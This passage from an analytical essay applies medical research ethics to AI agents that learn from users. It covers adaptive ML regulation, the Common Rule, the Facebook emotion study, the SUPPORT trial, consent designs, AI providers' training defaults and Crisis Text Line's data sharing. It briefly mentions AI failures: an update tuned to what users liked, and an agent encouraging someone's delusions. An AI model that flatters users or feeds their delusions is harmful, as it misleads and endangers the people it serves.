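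It is less clear that the result is *knowledge*. Sparrow and colleagues point out that people who demand explainable AI assume that models contain knowledge in a form humans find hard to read. A regulator could still reply that knowledge means findings someone can state and check, and that a small change to billions of weights is not such a finding.

Sparrow and colleagues' most troubling point would hold whether or not this learning is called research. Copies of a system that learn separately at different hospitals come to perform differently, which Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, call synchronic variation. Manufacturers can prevent it by pooling the data and training all the copies together. But a pooled model may suit only the largest group of patients, so some patients will contribute data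 to an update that makes care worse for people like them. Sparrow and colleagues think this would use those patients as mere means. The tenants who can't move are in the same position when a provider learns from everyone that the firm letter usually works.

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several commentaries on the paper. Aquino and Carter (2024), in *Adaptive Medical Machine Learning Models Should Not Be Classified as Perpetual Research*, reject the label but agree that these systems need new regulation. DeCamp and Kao (2024), in *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research*, ask in their subtitle whether the cure fits the disease.

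Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, suggests treating an adaptive system like a trainee doctor. As Mitchell (2024) summarises his reasoning in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, trainees are also fallible, biased and constantly changing, so senior doctors supervise them. Supervision suits a changing system better than a single approval before sale. But a bad update can affect every hospital using the model, whereas a trainee's mistakes affect only her own patients. A supervisor also has to know the work better than the trainee does, which may not be true of Ana, who is her agent's only supervisor and gave it the job because she dislikes negotiating.

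Sparrow and colleagues consider several solutions, including giving up continuous learning except where it serves one patient. They regard a special exemption from the research rules as unprincipled. The most practical of their options is to let a subset of devices learn, treat that as research with proper protections, and then pass the results on to the rest. Many software companies already release updates to a small group first, so they would only have to acknowledge that this group is taking part in a study.

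### Whom the research rules bind

American law on this starts with the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with people, which defines research as a "systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". According to UNC's *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*, the policy covers living people when an investigator learns about them by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. MICA's *Institutional Review Board* notes that, under the definition, service programmes may include research. A provider therefore couldn't rule out research just by calling its agent a service.

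Merrimack College's *The Common Rule* lists four kinds of activity that the rule excludes: some scholarship and journalism, some public health surveillance, some criminal investigations and some national security work. Improving a product is not on the list, so it falls outside the rule only when its designers aren't seeking generalisable knowledge, and the designers themselves get to say what they were seeking.

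But the Common Rule binds very few technology companies. It applies to research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports, according to training material from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and support can include help other than money (HHS, 2022). Many universities choose to follow it for all their research. The rules don't cover privately funded work that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate, unless the organisation chooses to apply them, according to WCG's *Questions on regulations for process development and purchased human cells*. The FDA has its own definitions of research and subject, as Marshall University's *What is human subject research?* notes, so a company testing a medical device may have to follow those instead. Maryland requires anyone doing research on people there to follow the federal rules, even when federal law doesn't.

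Ana's provider, a private company that helps people with leases, would usually be free to do all five activities in the table without asking a review board. The middle column therefore shows how the Common Rule would probably classify each activity if the rule applied. The right-hand column describes what could happen to the user.

| Activity | Is it research under the Common Rule's definition? | What risk and burden suggest |
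|---|---|---|
| Memory for one user | No, because it only serves her | No outside review, but she should be able to see and delete the notes |
| Monitoring for harm | Usually not, if the aim is to find and fix faults in the product; yes, if the aim is to answer a general question | Little risk to her treatment, but a real risk to her privacy, so strict limits on access and reuse |
| Routine retraining on logs | Disputed: Sparrow and colleagues' reasoning says yes, but a company would call it product improvement | Little protection for routine tasks; much more for sensitive records or users with opposed interests |
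| Randomised comparison of two versions | Yes, if the aim is a general conclusion; probably not, if the company only wants to choose a version | Depends on the worse version and the task; independent review beforehand where a bad result could cost someone her home or health |
| Published study | Usually, though publication alone doesn't make a project research | Depends on what the researchers did to users; a study of old, anonymous logs may be safer than an unpublished test |

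The two answers differ most for the last two activities. A provider that secretly tests a risky negotiating style and keeps the results to itself may not be doing research in the legal sense, even though all the harm to tenants could come from its test. But a professor who analyses last year's anonymous letters and publishes her findings may have to consult a review board.

Hospitals use the same distinction today. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a trial run of software that writes up clinical visits. The health system didn't seek ethical review because it classed the project as performance improvement and wasn't seeking generalisable knowledge. It then published the results in a medical journal. Staff took part voluntarily and an internal committee oversaw the project, so the decision may well have been reasonable. But other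 hospitals can now learn from the article, and most people would call that generalisable knowledge.

Computer scientists who do publish haven't consistently followed medicine's practice of reporting ethical review and consent. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences. Among those that had collected new data from people, 25.8% reported independent ethical review and 17.5% reported consent. Some researchers may have obtained both without saying so. The share reporting review was 53.6% at one conference and 9.9% at the other, which suggests that reporting depends considerably on what a conference expects of its authors.

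Monitoring deserves more encouragement than it gets. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) observes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that regular reporting doesn't cover some problems, such as worse performance for particular groups. If a provider could avoid awkward questions by not looking for such problems, it would have a bad incentive not to look, just like a hospital that avoids review by not measuring its infections.

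### Facebook's experiment on emotions

The best-known dispute about companies experimenting on users concerned a study that was mild compared with what an agent could do. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the list of posts from their friends. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results of the experiment, which tested whether people's emotions spread through text alone.

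Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. For some users, Facebook gave each positive post a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden whenever they loaded the feed. For others, it hid negative posts in the same way. For two control groups, it hid a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts.

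When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest change was about one word in a thousand. Kramer and colleagues pointed out that even tiny effects add up on a network of that size.

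The average harm was therefore probably very small, but the study can't show that nobody suffered more, because it measured people's words rather than their moods and didn't screen out people who were already depressed. The participants also weren't told about the study at the time.

The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they joined. Forbes later reported that the policy didn't mention research until four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its review board didn't need to assess the project, because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had only worked with the results. A few weeks after publishing the paper, the journal issued an expression of concern. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common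 Rule, but worried that its practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

Facebook's defenders had a good point, however. The company was already choosing which posts people saw, and it kept changing how it chose. If it had permanently shown everyone fewer sad posts without measuring the effect, hardly anyone would have called that an experiment, even though it would have affected many more people and nobody would have learned anything from it.

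### Do people object to comparisons by mistake?

In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) tested whether people think this way. Their 16 studies had 5,873 participants, including health professionals, and covered subjects from hospital care to self-driving cars.

One scenario, based on Pronovost's problem, described a hospital director who wants doctors to follow the safety steps for inserting catheters. Each participant rated how appropriate one of three decisions was. The director would either print the steps on the back of every doctor's badge, put up posters in every procedure room, or assign patients at random to one arrangement or the other for a year and then adopt whichever had the better survival rate. People often found the comparison inappropriate even though most found both badges and posters acceptable.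 The effect was no weaker among people with more education or knowledge of science.

With this design, an experiment can draw more objections than either policy even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. Suppose 20% of people dislike badges, a different 20% dislike posters, and nobody minds experiments. Each policy then draws objections from 20% of the people who read about it, while the experiment draws objections from 40% because it includes both. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) made a related criticism in *Critical Condition*, a set of six studies about companies. They found that people didn't dislike an experiment more than the worst policy it contained, and concluded that people object to unpopular policies, not experiments.

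Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) therefore showed all three decisions to the same people in five further studies with 1,955 participants. Many still disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies. So some people object to the comparison itself, though the number depends on the example and how researchers ask.

Fried's view that a doctor who chooses at random fails to give personal care doesn't justify them, because the alternatives in these scenarios aren't personal either. In one, a doctor decides to give all his patients with high blood pressure drug A, to give them all drug B, or to assign the drugs at random and see which works better. If he has no reason to prefer either drug, putting everyone on drug A is no more personal than tossing a coin, so it is a mistake to accept the uniform choice but reject the random one on grounds of personal care.

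Some people may be uncomfortable when a director tests badges in an experiment, because it shows that he doesn't know whether they work. That is understandable, but he would know no more if he ordered badges for everyone, even though people might then assume he did. Others may suspect that an experimenter cares more about the result than about them, and they are sometimes right.

The objection is much more reasonable when the agent would otherwise have judged each case individually. If Ana's agent would have chosen the careful letter because she can't move, and a random draw gives her the firm one, the experiment has taken away the judgement she wanted an agent for. In the trial on 100 tenants, the engineers also thought the new opening was worse on average. Meyer and colleagues' results don't show that a user would be wrong to refuse either of these.

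They do bear on choices between whole versions of a model. A provider has to give Ana some version, and it usually can't work out which would suit her best. Testing a new version on a few users is better than releasing it to everybody without checking, provided the test measures something that matters. OpenAI's comparisons before the GPT-4o update didn't meet that condition, since they mostly measured what users liked.

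### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Medical research ethics relies on a doctor who can lose her licence. She may be torn between her patient and her study, but she has a professional duty to him and can take him out of the trial if it is hurting him. Nobody at Ana's provider has that role. The engineers who choose the experiment have never heard of Ana, and they work for the company that wants the results. McKee therefore adds accountability to the usual principles of research ethics, and notes that AI companies also have far more money and legal knowledge than the people they study.

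Respect for clinicians' judgement, one of the seven obligations that Faden and colleagues proposed, has no obvious equivalent for personal AI agents. The case for independent review is stronger, because a reviewer may be the only person in the process whose job is to think about the user. The duty to give optimal care still applies if the provider has promised to act for the user, but it falls on the company because there is no individual professional to take it on.

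A provider also usually keeps its improved model and charges for it. By contrast, when a hospital finds a better way to insert catheters, other hospitals can copy it, and their patients benefit too. Drug companies do patent what they learn from volunteers, but patents expire, and American law requires the sponsors of many drug trials to publish their results.

The patients' duty to contribute mostly does not apply to users of an AI assistant. A user may have good reason to share data in exchange for a better or cheaper assistant, but that is a bargain she has no duty to accept. The duty is more plausible for findings about danger, such as signs that an agent is encouraging someone's delusions, if the provider shares them with its competitors and the public. The rule against placing the burdens on one group still applies in full, and it matters more when that group would have to pay to enjoy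 the benefits.

A blood pressure clinic knows roughly what is at stake when it runs a trial. An assistant may order Ana's groceries in the morning, write to her landlord at lunch and discuss a pain in her chest at night. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, offer a way to compare tests, including live A/B tests. They value a test *a* as

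*u*(*a*) = E[information gained] − E[harm] − E[cost],

where E stands for the expected amount and the harm is a weighted sum of different kinds, such as unfairness and loss of privacy. The formula makes a team state what it expects to learn and at whose expense. As Gupta and colleagues warn, though, two tests can have the same expected harm and distribute it very differently. Ten thousand people who each lose a minute to a confusing menu may balance, on paper, one person who loses her flat.

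Sorting activities by risk is the part of the medical framework that fits assistants best, as long as the provider sorts by task and not by product. A provider testing a new opening for lease negotiations can restrict the test to tenants with little to lose. It is much harder to limit the risk of testing a new version of the whole model. If a provider with 100 million users tests one on 1% of them, a million people will use it for everything they ask the assistant to do. If one in 10,000 of them is in a serious crisis that week, the test will include about 100 people whom no review board would have allowed into an experiment without special safeguards.

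Ana can't take her letter back out of a trained model, so her right to withdraw protects her less than it would protect a drug trial participant, who can stop taking the drug. More of her protection therefore has to come before training. In 2019 the FDA proposed a similar approach for adaptive medical devices, in which manufacturers would describe in advance how a system might change and how they would control the risks. Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, likewise wants trials of autonomous medical AI to specify beforehand what will happen if the model changes or fails.

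How well such plans can work depends on how fast the system learns. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* distinguishes systems that update almost continuously from those that engineers retrain and release in batches. With batches, someone can check the new model before it reaches patients, and the manufacturer can keep the old one in case it needs to switch back. Cursor's five-hour cycle, if it ran day and night, would produce about 1,750 versions a year. A review board could not examine each version, but it could examine the reward, decide which tasks the system may learn from, and specify which results would require the company to stop.

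## When must users agree to being learned from?

Even if a review board approved every test a provider runs, Ana might still want a say. Whether she is entitled to one depends partly on what consent is for. *Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials* reviews the debate over pragmatic trials, which compare treatments in ordinary care. It reports that most authors see consent as protection against the added risks of research, so they see little need for it when a study adds almost no risk. The other view is that people have a right to decide whether to take part in an experiment, however safe it is. Fiduciary law is closer to the second view. Boardman had to give up his profit, even though he had made the trust richer, because he didn't have the beneficiaries' informed consent.

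Both views require consent for risky learning. They disagree about learning that probably does the user no harm, which is most of it.

### Five ways to ask, or not to ask

With specific consent, Ana says yes or no to one described use of her data, such as training on this negotiation. This gives her the most control, because she knows what the conversation contains and what the provider wants it for. But if she sends her agent 20 messages a day, answering a ten-second request after each one would take her about 20 hours a year. She would soon start clicking without reading, and her consent would mean very little.

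With broad consent, a person agrees once to a whole category of future uses. Biobanks, which store donated blood and tissue, often rely on it because nobody knows at the time of donation what scientists will want to study. Giving broad consent takes Ana a minute and lets her refuse uses she dislikes in principle. However, she can't judge conversations she hasn't had yet. If she agreed when she was using the agent for recipes, she wasn't considering whether it should learn from later conversations about her landlord.

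In integrated consent, as *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* describes it, the clinician explains a study's main features during a normal visit and asks whether the patient wants to take part. The cancer trials in *The Rethinking Clinical Trials (REaCT) Program* work this way. The oncologist gives the patient a written outline, answers her questions and records the discussion in her notes, and the patient signs nothing. Once the lease was settled, Ana's agent could ask her whether the provider may learn from it. She would then know exactly what she had revealed, and answering would take a few seconds.

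Whoever asks for consent can influence the answer. Interviewees in *The ethical challenges raised in the design and conduct of pragmatic trials* saw recruitment by a patient's own doctor as a potentially bigger issue in pragmatic trials than in other trials. An agent could be worse than a doctor, because a provider that rewarded it each time a user agreed would train it to persuade. The provider should therefore write the consent question itself and not use users' answers to reward the agent.

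Under notice with opt-out, the provider tells users what it does and goes ahead unless they object. This protects people who read the notice, care about it and find the switch, and it requires no time from everyone else. A waiver removes the individual decision, so someone else has to judge whether the use is acceptable. Hospitals can soften a waiver with what *Who is willing to participate in low-risk pragmatic clinical trials without consent?* calls general notification. Brochures, posters and letters tell patients that research is going on and that the hospital will enrol them without asking about each study.

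A provider can also seek Ana's consent separately for what it does to her and for what it records about her. If it gives one version of the agent to everyone in her city and a different version to everyone in another, she can't choose her version, but she can still keep her conversations out of the analysis.

Asking also changes who ends up in the data. Take the firm letter again, with its gain of $10 a month for the 80 tenants in 100 who can move, its loss of $100 for the other 20, and its average loss of $12. Suppose the provider asks for specific consent, and 60% of the tenants who can move agree but only 20% of those who can't, because they feel more exposed. The data then cover 48 of the first group and 4 of the second, and the firm letter appears to change the average tenant's savings by

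(48 × $10 − 4 × $100) / 52 ≈ +$1.54.

The provider would conclude that the firm letter is slightly better, when it is actually much worse. If the provider used an opt-out instead, and 90% of the first group and 80% of the second stayed in, it would estimate −$10, which is close to the truth.

Medical researchers have the same worry. *Building an Opt-Out Model for Service-Level Consent* describes a planned trial in sexual health clinics. The researchers had struggled to recruit people in earlier work, and they feared that asking each patient for consent would again leave them with too few to interpret the results.

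A provider can often correct for refusals without overriding them. If a short anonymous survey shows that 20% of tenants can't move, the provider can count the 4 who can't move as 20 and the 48 who can as 80, which gives −$12 again. This works only if enough people in each group agreed and they resemble those who refused. A provider worried about biased data should therefore find out which kinds of users refuse, since that worry only occasionally justifies not asking for consent.

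### The argument for dispensing with consent

Faden, Beauchamp and Kass (2014), in *Informed Consent, Comparative Effectiveness, and Learning Health Care*, asked whether randomised comparisons of common treatments always require informed consent, and answered no. They thought that a slow consent process can harm patients when it prevents doctors from learning which treatment works better. Applied Clinical Trials' *Patient Consent to Research Not Always Necessary, Bioethicists Say* (2014) sets out their three tiers:

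- If a study has no negative effect on anything patients care about, the health system tells patients publicly that it is taking place and does not ask for consent.
- If it has minor but meaningful effects, the system notifies the patients concerned, who can decline.
- If it could make patients worse off, each patient must give written consent.

Their examples for the first two tiers included comparing emails with text messages as medication reminders, and comparing two common blood pressure drugs while leaving doctors free to change the prescription. Ethics committees with a significant number of patient members would decide each study's tier.

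The argument is most persuasive when the alternative to a trial is guesswork. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* points out that when doctors choose between two treatments without good evidence, a trial only replaces an arbitrary choice with a random one. The same is true when a provider has to give Ana one of two versions of its model and can't tell which is better for her.

But Faden and her co-authors said these rules would suit only a mature learning health system with strong ethical oversight, and that no such system existed yet. AI providers are further from meeting that condition than hospitals were, since few of them let users help decide which experiments are harmless.

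### The SUPPORT trial

Much of the argument depends on the claim that patients in a comparison get nothing unusual. That claim was central to a bitter dispute over SUPPORT, an American trial in extremely premature babies.

These babies often need extra oxygen. Too much can damage their eyes and blind them, and too little may kill them. The researchers randomly assigned 1,316 babies to a target blood oxygen saturation of either 85–89% or 91–95%. Babies with the lower target had less eye disease, but more of them died.

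Their parents had consented before the birth, so the dispute was about the content of the consent forms. In 2013 OHRP, the agency that had investigated Pronovost's catheter programme, found that the forms did not describe reasonably foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. The investigators defended the forms, as did the heads of the agencies that had funded the trial, the editor of the journal that published it and many bioethicists. They argued that both targets fell within the range doctors already used, so the trial had added no foreseeable risk. Some people used the same reasoning to suggest that such a trial could have gone ahead without consent.

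Cortés-Puch, Wesley and colleagues (2016) checked this in *Usual Care and Informed Consent in Clinical Trials of Oxygen Management*. Doctors did sometimes accept saturations as low as 85%, but the upper limit was at least 92% in reports from more than 100 centres, with one exception from the early 1990s. Staff also tended to keep babies near the top of the range. Hardly any baby in ordinary care had a target of 85–89%. In similar trials that published the figures, babies with the low target spent almost twice as long below its lower limit as babies in comparable ordinary units spent below theirs.

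None of the 22 consent forms said that the low target was experimental. Twenty described the two ranges as standard or usual care, or as an approach that some units preferred, and eleven said that taking part would not predictably increase the baby's risk. Two of the paper's six authors worked for Public Citizen, an advocacy group, but anyone can easily check the published target ranges.

The best defence of the investigators is that they didn't know the lower oxygen target would lead to more deaths. According to *Comparative effectiveness research*, the evidence when the trial began showed no difference in survival within the range of targets the trial used. That is a good reply to the charge of recklessness, but a weaker one to parents who wanted to know that a computer would choose their child's oxygen target, partly to learn how the choice affected death and blindness.

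SUPPORT shows that a range of treatments can be "usual care" even when a particular treatment within that range is not. A provider could make the same mistake by assigning the firm and careful letters at random and calling both normal, since no good agent would send the firm one to a tenant who can't move. Before claiming that a comparison is too harmless to need consent, a provider should check what users like Ana usually get, using its logs, which are far better records for this than the hospitals had.

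American rules allow a board to waive consent only when a study involves "minimal risk", which means no more risk than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. *Waived Consent in Perinatal/Neonatal Research* explains why this is hard to apply to premature babies, who are in danger every day. The standard is awkward for personal agents too. A user facing eviction already has a high level of risk in her daily life, and that shouldn't make it easier for a provider to experiment on her.

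### What patients and users say they want

People tend to ask for more consent than most of the ethicists think necessary. *Patients' beliefs regarding informed consent for low-risk pragmatic trials* cites surveys in the United States and Spain in which most people endorsed written consent even for low-risk trials. The Spanish survey asked 2,008 adults about two very low-risk studies, one comparing two similar blood pressure drugs and the other comparing taking the same drug in the morning or at night. A substantial minority were content with general notification.

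Results differ when researchers ask whether people would take part. In *Willingness to participate in pragmatic dialysis trials*, kidney patients and doctors were about equally comfortable with opting in, opting out and simply being notified. Both groups were less willing to take part if patients would not be told about the trial, but two-thirds of the patients would still have let their clinic join. The review *Empirical research related to the ethics of pragmatic clinical trials* similarly reports that patients generally accept simpler consent for low-risk studies if they have a clear and easy way to opt out. Notification alone causes more concern, especially when a trial affects an individual's treatment.

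These answers are compatible, because someone can prefer a signed form when a survey offers one and still be comfortable with less. Most of the patients seem to mind secrecy more than the lack of a signature. But they were thinking about hospitals, which many people trust more than technology companies.

There is less evidence about AI users. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their past chats. The participants judged 215 of these inferences and were more often curious than upset. They were generally comfortable with the provider using the inferences to improve its conversations with them, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them. The sample is too small to represent a billion users, and people willing to hand over their chat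 history for a study probably worry less about privacy than most. The researchers also didn't ask participants how they would feel if a stranger's agent used the inferences to bargain against people like them.

### What the main assistants do by default

In late 2026, AI companies usually notify consumers that their data may be used for learning and let them opt out. The table summarises the pages where OpenAI, Anthropic (in *How long do you store my data?*), Google and Microsoft explain their practices to users.

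| Assistant | Does it train on consumers' chats? | How long does the provider keep them? | What happens if the user turns training off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Indefinitely, according to its 2025 policies | New chats stay out of training |
| Claude | Only if the user's setting allows it | Up to five years, de-identified, with training on; 30 days otherwise | Old and new chats stay out of future training, but models already trained or in training keep what they learned |
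| Gemini | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that people have reviewed; 72 hours with the setting off | Future chats stay out, unless the user sends feedback |
| Copilot | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months, unless the user deletes them sooner | Microsoft stops using her conversations for training |

Businesses get better terms than individuals. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and Anthropic's consumer terms don't apply to its commercial, government or education customers. An individual can't get the same treatment just by paying, since Anthropic's paid Pro and Max plans have the same training setting as its free plan.

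The off switches also have exceptions. Google's settings don't stop it from turning chats into anonymised data that it uses to improve its services. Even with training off, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train models that detect misuse, as its page *Is my data used for model training?* explains. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for training on a user's full working environment, which the ChatGPT setting doesn't affect.

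Google says that in Europe it relies on users' consent for its Memory feature, but for training models on their typed chats it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows a company to use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. A duty of loyalty would suggest the opposite, because Memory serves the user who supplied the data, while training mostly serves other people and Google.

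*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from six American developers: these four companies, Amazon and Meta. It concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Amazon's written policies didn't mention the practice, and the researchers learned of it from a notice in the chatbot. Meta offered no clear way to opt out. The researchers had to read six documents to understand OpenAI's practices, which is a lot to expect of an ordinary user.

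Companies treated teenagers very differently. Microsoft said it didn't train on data from signed-in users under 18, and Google trained on theirs only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate rule for teenagers, so King and colleagues thought these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default.

King and colleagues want the law to require an opt-in, mainly because most people never change a default, particularly one whose effects they can't see. That is well established for defaults in general, but neither their study nor the providers' pages include the number of people who turn training off, though the providers must know it. If 90% of users stayed in under an opt-out, they might approve of the training or might never have opened the settings.

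A provider could test whether users are choosing to share their data or just following the default. It could show some new users a switch that starts on, others a switch that starts off, and others a question with no answer filled in. Suppose 90% of the first group and 30% of the second ended up sharing. At least 60% of users would then be following the default, and the provider would have no good reason to call their participation consent.

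Anthropic came close to the third design in 2025, when it told existing users they had to make a choice by 8 October to keep using Claude. King and colleagues still class the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Whether a forced choice amounts to affirmative consent depends on details like which answer is preselected.

Microsoft gives the best argument against requiring an opt-in. It says in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that consumers' conversations are more varied than its other training data and teach its models colloquial phrases and local references. If people in some regions rarely opted in, the assistant might understand them less well. But Microsoft could invite those people to take part, or pay them, without assuming that everyone else has agreed.

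### When helping the next person became a business

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit, lets people in distress exchange text messages with trained volunteers. Its first automatic reply includes its terms of service and privacy policy, and the organization said that everyone who texted had consented to them. But danah boyd, a technology researcher who was on the board from the beginning, writes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that nobody in a crisis reads legal terms, so the board had to decide for itself which uses of the messages were right.

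The first uses are easy to defend. Supervisors used conversations to train volunteers better, and boyd thought it would have been unethical not to. When too many people texted at once, software analysed their messages so that volunteers could answer those in the most danger first. The board then allowed outside researchers to study scrubbed data if their projects could help the helpline's mission, under contracts that forbade them to identify anyone.

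Next, the helpline's founder proposed a company, Loris.ai, that would train people in other workplaces to handle difficult conversations. The board had refused to sell data outright, but it let Loris use scrubbed messages. The helpline kept a significant share in the company. boyd voted for this, hoping that if more people learned to show empathy, fewer would need a crisis line. Loris ended up selling AI software that helps customer service agents respond to the customer's mood. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris advertised that its system drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages.

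The arrangement caused outrage when the press reported it in January 2022. Within days the helpline stopped sharing data and asked Loris to delete what it had. It said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. boyd now regrets the vote.

The helpline had removed names and other identifying details, and the published accounts don't describe anyone whom Loris exposed, so identification wasn't the main problem. People objected because someone who texts a helpline in crisis may be glad to help the next person in crisis, but she has no reason to help a shop deal with complaints. boyd describes texters as in effect paying it forward, which fits training volunteers much better than it fits customer service software. The terms of service covered both uses, so accepting them couldn't show which one a texter would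 have agreed to.

Outside approval was just as easy to stretch beyond what it covered. The helpline's defence cited praise from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a watchdog. According to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company*, the watchdog replied that it had discussed only data sharing with academics and knew nothing about the commercial deal.

Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, suggests that Crisis Text Line's central mistake may have been promising never to share the data with commercial companies and then changing course. He edits the journal that had published the helpline's guidelines for sharing data with researchers, and still thinks those guidelines were good. A narrower permission was possible. Shout, a British helpline that uses the same platform, told the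 BBC that its contract allowed Crisis Text Line to use Shout's anonymised data only to provide and improve that platform.

Consent to learning should therefore cover a specific purpose as well as a kind of data, and a new purpose should require a new request. If Ana lets her provider use her negotiation to improve tenants' letters, she has not agreed to help it build a pricing tool for landlords.

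### Do users owe their data to each other?

OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues see the label as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. But if users owe each other their data, some guilt might be appropriate.

The argument for such a duty is that users who refuse are free riding. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their own freedom in a joint enterprise, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. On this view, Ana owes other users her data because she benefits from theirs.

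Robert Nozick replied in 1974 with the example of neighbours who take turns entertaining the street over a public address system. He thought that you wouldn't have to give up a day when your turn came, even if you had enjoyed listening, because you never agreed to the scheme. Ana has a weaker case for refusing than Nozick's listener, because she went looking for the agent and could stop using it. But she signed up for a product, and it isn't obvious that this makes her part of a joint enterprise with the other customers. Supermarkets also improve by studying what people buy, and hardly anyone thinks that a shopper without a loyalty card is cheating the others.

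Another objection to a duty to agree is that the provider profits from what the agent learns, while users have no vote and no share of the profits. Other users still benefit, so this weakens the duty without quite removing it.

Many users also already pay for the service. Under the medical framework, money can't replace a patient's contribution, but an AI provider can often buy what it needs. It can hire people to rate replies or conduct practice negotiations. If only real users will do, as Cursor's engineers believe, it can offer them a discount. This argument is weaker for people on free plans, but many of them give their attention instead, since both OpenAI and Microsoft have introduced personalised advertising in their assistants.

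The strongest evidence against a duty to agree is how providers treat businesses. A law firm that uses ChatGPT Business benefits from what the model learned from consumers' conversations, but by default it contributes nothing. If refusing were unfair, business customers would be the largest free riders, and the providers set the terms that allow this. They presumably did so because companies would not accept anything else. That suggests individuals contribute mainly because they have less bargaining power, rather than because fairness requires it.

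Users probably have no general duty to let a provider learn from them. They may have a modest duty to report dangerous failures, such as an agent that nearly paid a fraudster, because a short report can spare someone else a serious loss. Even if users did owe each other their data, the provider would still have to ask them for it.

### Matching consent to the way the system learns

Memory requires the least formal consent. It is part of the service Ana asked for, and she can undo it, so the agent need only tell her that it is making a note and show her how to delete it. Before noting something as sensitive as a diagnosis, the agent should ask her, which it can do in the same conversation.

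Monitoring for harm is the best candidate for waiving consent and giving users general notice instead, as long as the provider uses what it sees only to protect them.

Notice with an easy opt-out is reasonable for small reactions, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggestion. If the provider keeps only the reaction and not the code around it, the record reveals very little. The user may also benefit within a day, and asking for her consent would take more of her attention than the suggestion did.

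Training on the text of conversations requires affirmative consent, as does letting human reviewers read it. The text can contain things users would tell nobody else, and they can't take it back once a model has learned from it. Broad consent by type of task seems the best compromise. Ana could agree once to share conversations about recipes and travel, but those about health, money or a dispute would be excluded unless she agreed at the end of each task. A thumbs up shouldn't count as agreement to share the whole conversation unless the button is labeled that way. Developers could easily offer two buttons, one that sends only the rating and one that also sends the conversation.

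Ana gave the agent access to emails and bank records for one job only, so the provider needs her specific consent to train on them. Some of those records also contain the words of other people, such as her landlord, who wrote half of the correspondence about the lease. Ana can't consent for him, so the provider should remove his messages before training on hers.

In live comparisons, whether a user must agree depends on what she would otherwise have received. If the provider has to give her one version or another and has no reason to think either is worse for her, notice with an opt-out is enough, much as in the second of the 2014 tiers. If the new method looks worse, or replaces a choice the agent would have made for her individually, the provider should tell her the odds, let her exempt tasks she cares about, and get her agreement before it picks its testers.

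Consent works badly when what an agent learns from a user helps that user's opponents, as the pattern about parents and the second refusal does. Refusing would not protect Ana, and agreeing would help raise the rent of tenants who had refused. The provider has to keep such lessons out of landlords' agents even if every tenant has agreed.

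## What must users be told?

Ana's consent is only as good as her understanding of what she is agreeing to, and the provider has to supply most of that understanding. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in a case about a doctor who was learning from his patient without telling him.

### John Moore's cells

In October 1976, John Moore went to the University of California's medical centre in Los Angeles with hairy-cell leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. His doctor, David Golde, told him he had reason to fear for his life and recommended removing his spleen. Moore signed the consent form. He later alleged in a lawsuit that Golde and a colleague had arranged before the operation to take parts of the spleen for research unrelated to his care.

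For almost seven years afterwards, Moore kept travelling from Seattle so that Golde could take samples of his blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde told him the visits were necessary for his health. Meanwhile, Golde had grown a cell line, a culture that can reproduce indefinitely, from Moore's white blood cells. The university patented it, and a biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000. When Moore asked whether his cells had any commercial value, he was repeatedly told they had none.

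The case had not gone to trial, so the court assumed that all this was true. In *Moore v. Regents of University of California*, Justice Panelli (1990) held for the majority that these facts gave Moore a claim. A doctor who asks a patient to consent to a procedure must disclose any personal research or financial interest that may affect his medical judgement. Such an interest may tempt the doctor to order a test that is useful to science but does little for the patient. Moore had a claim even though removing his spleen had improved his condition.

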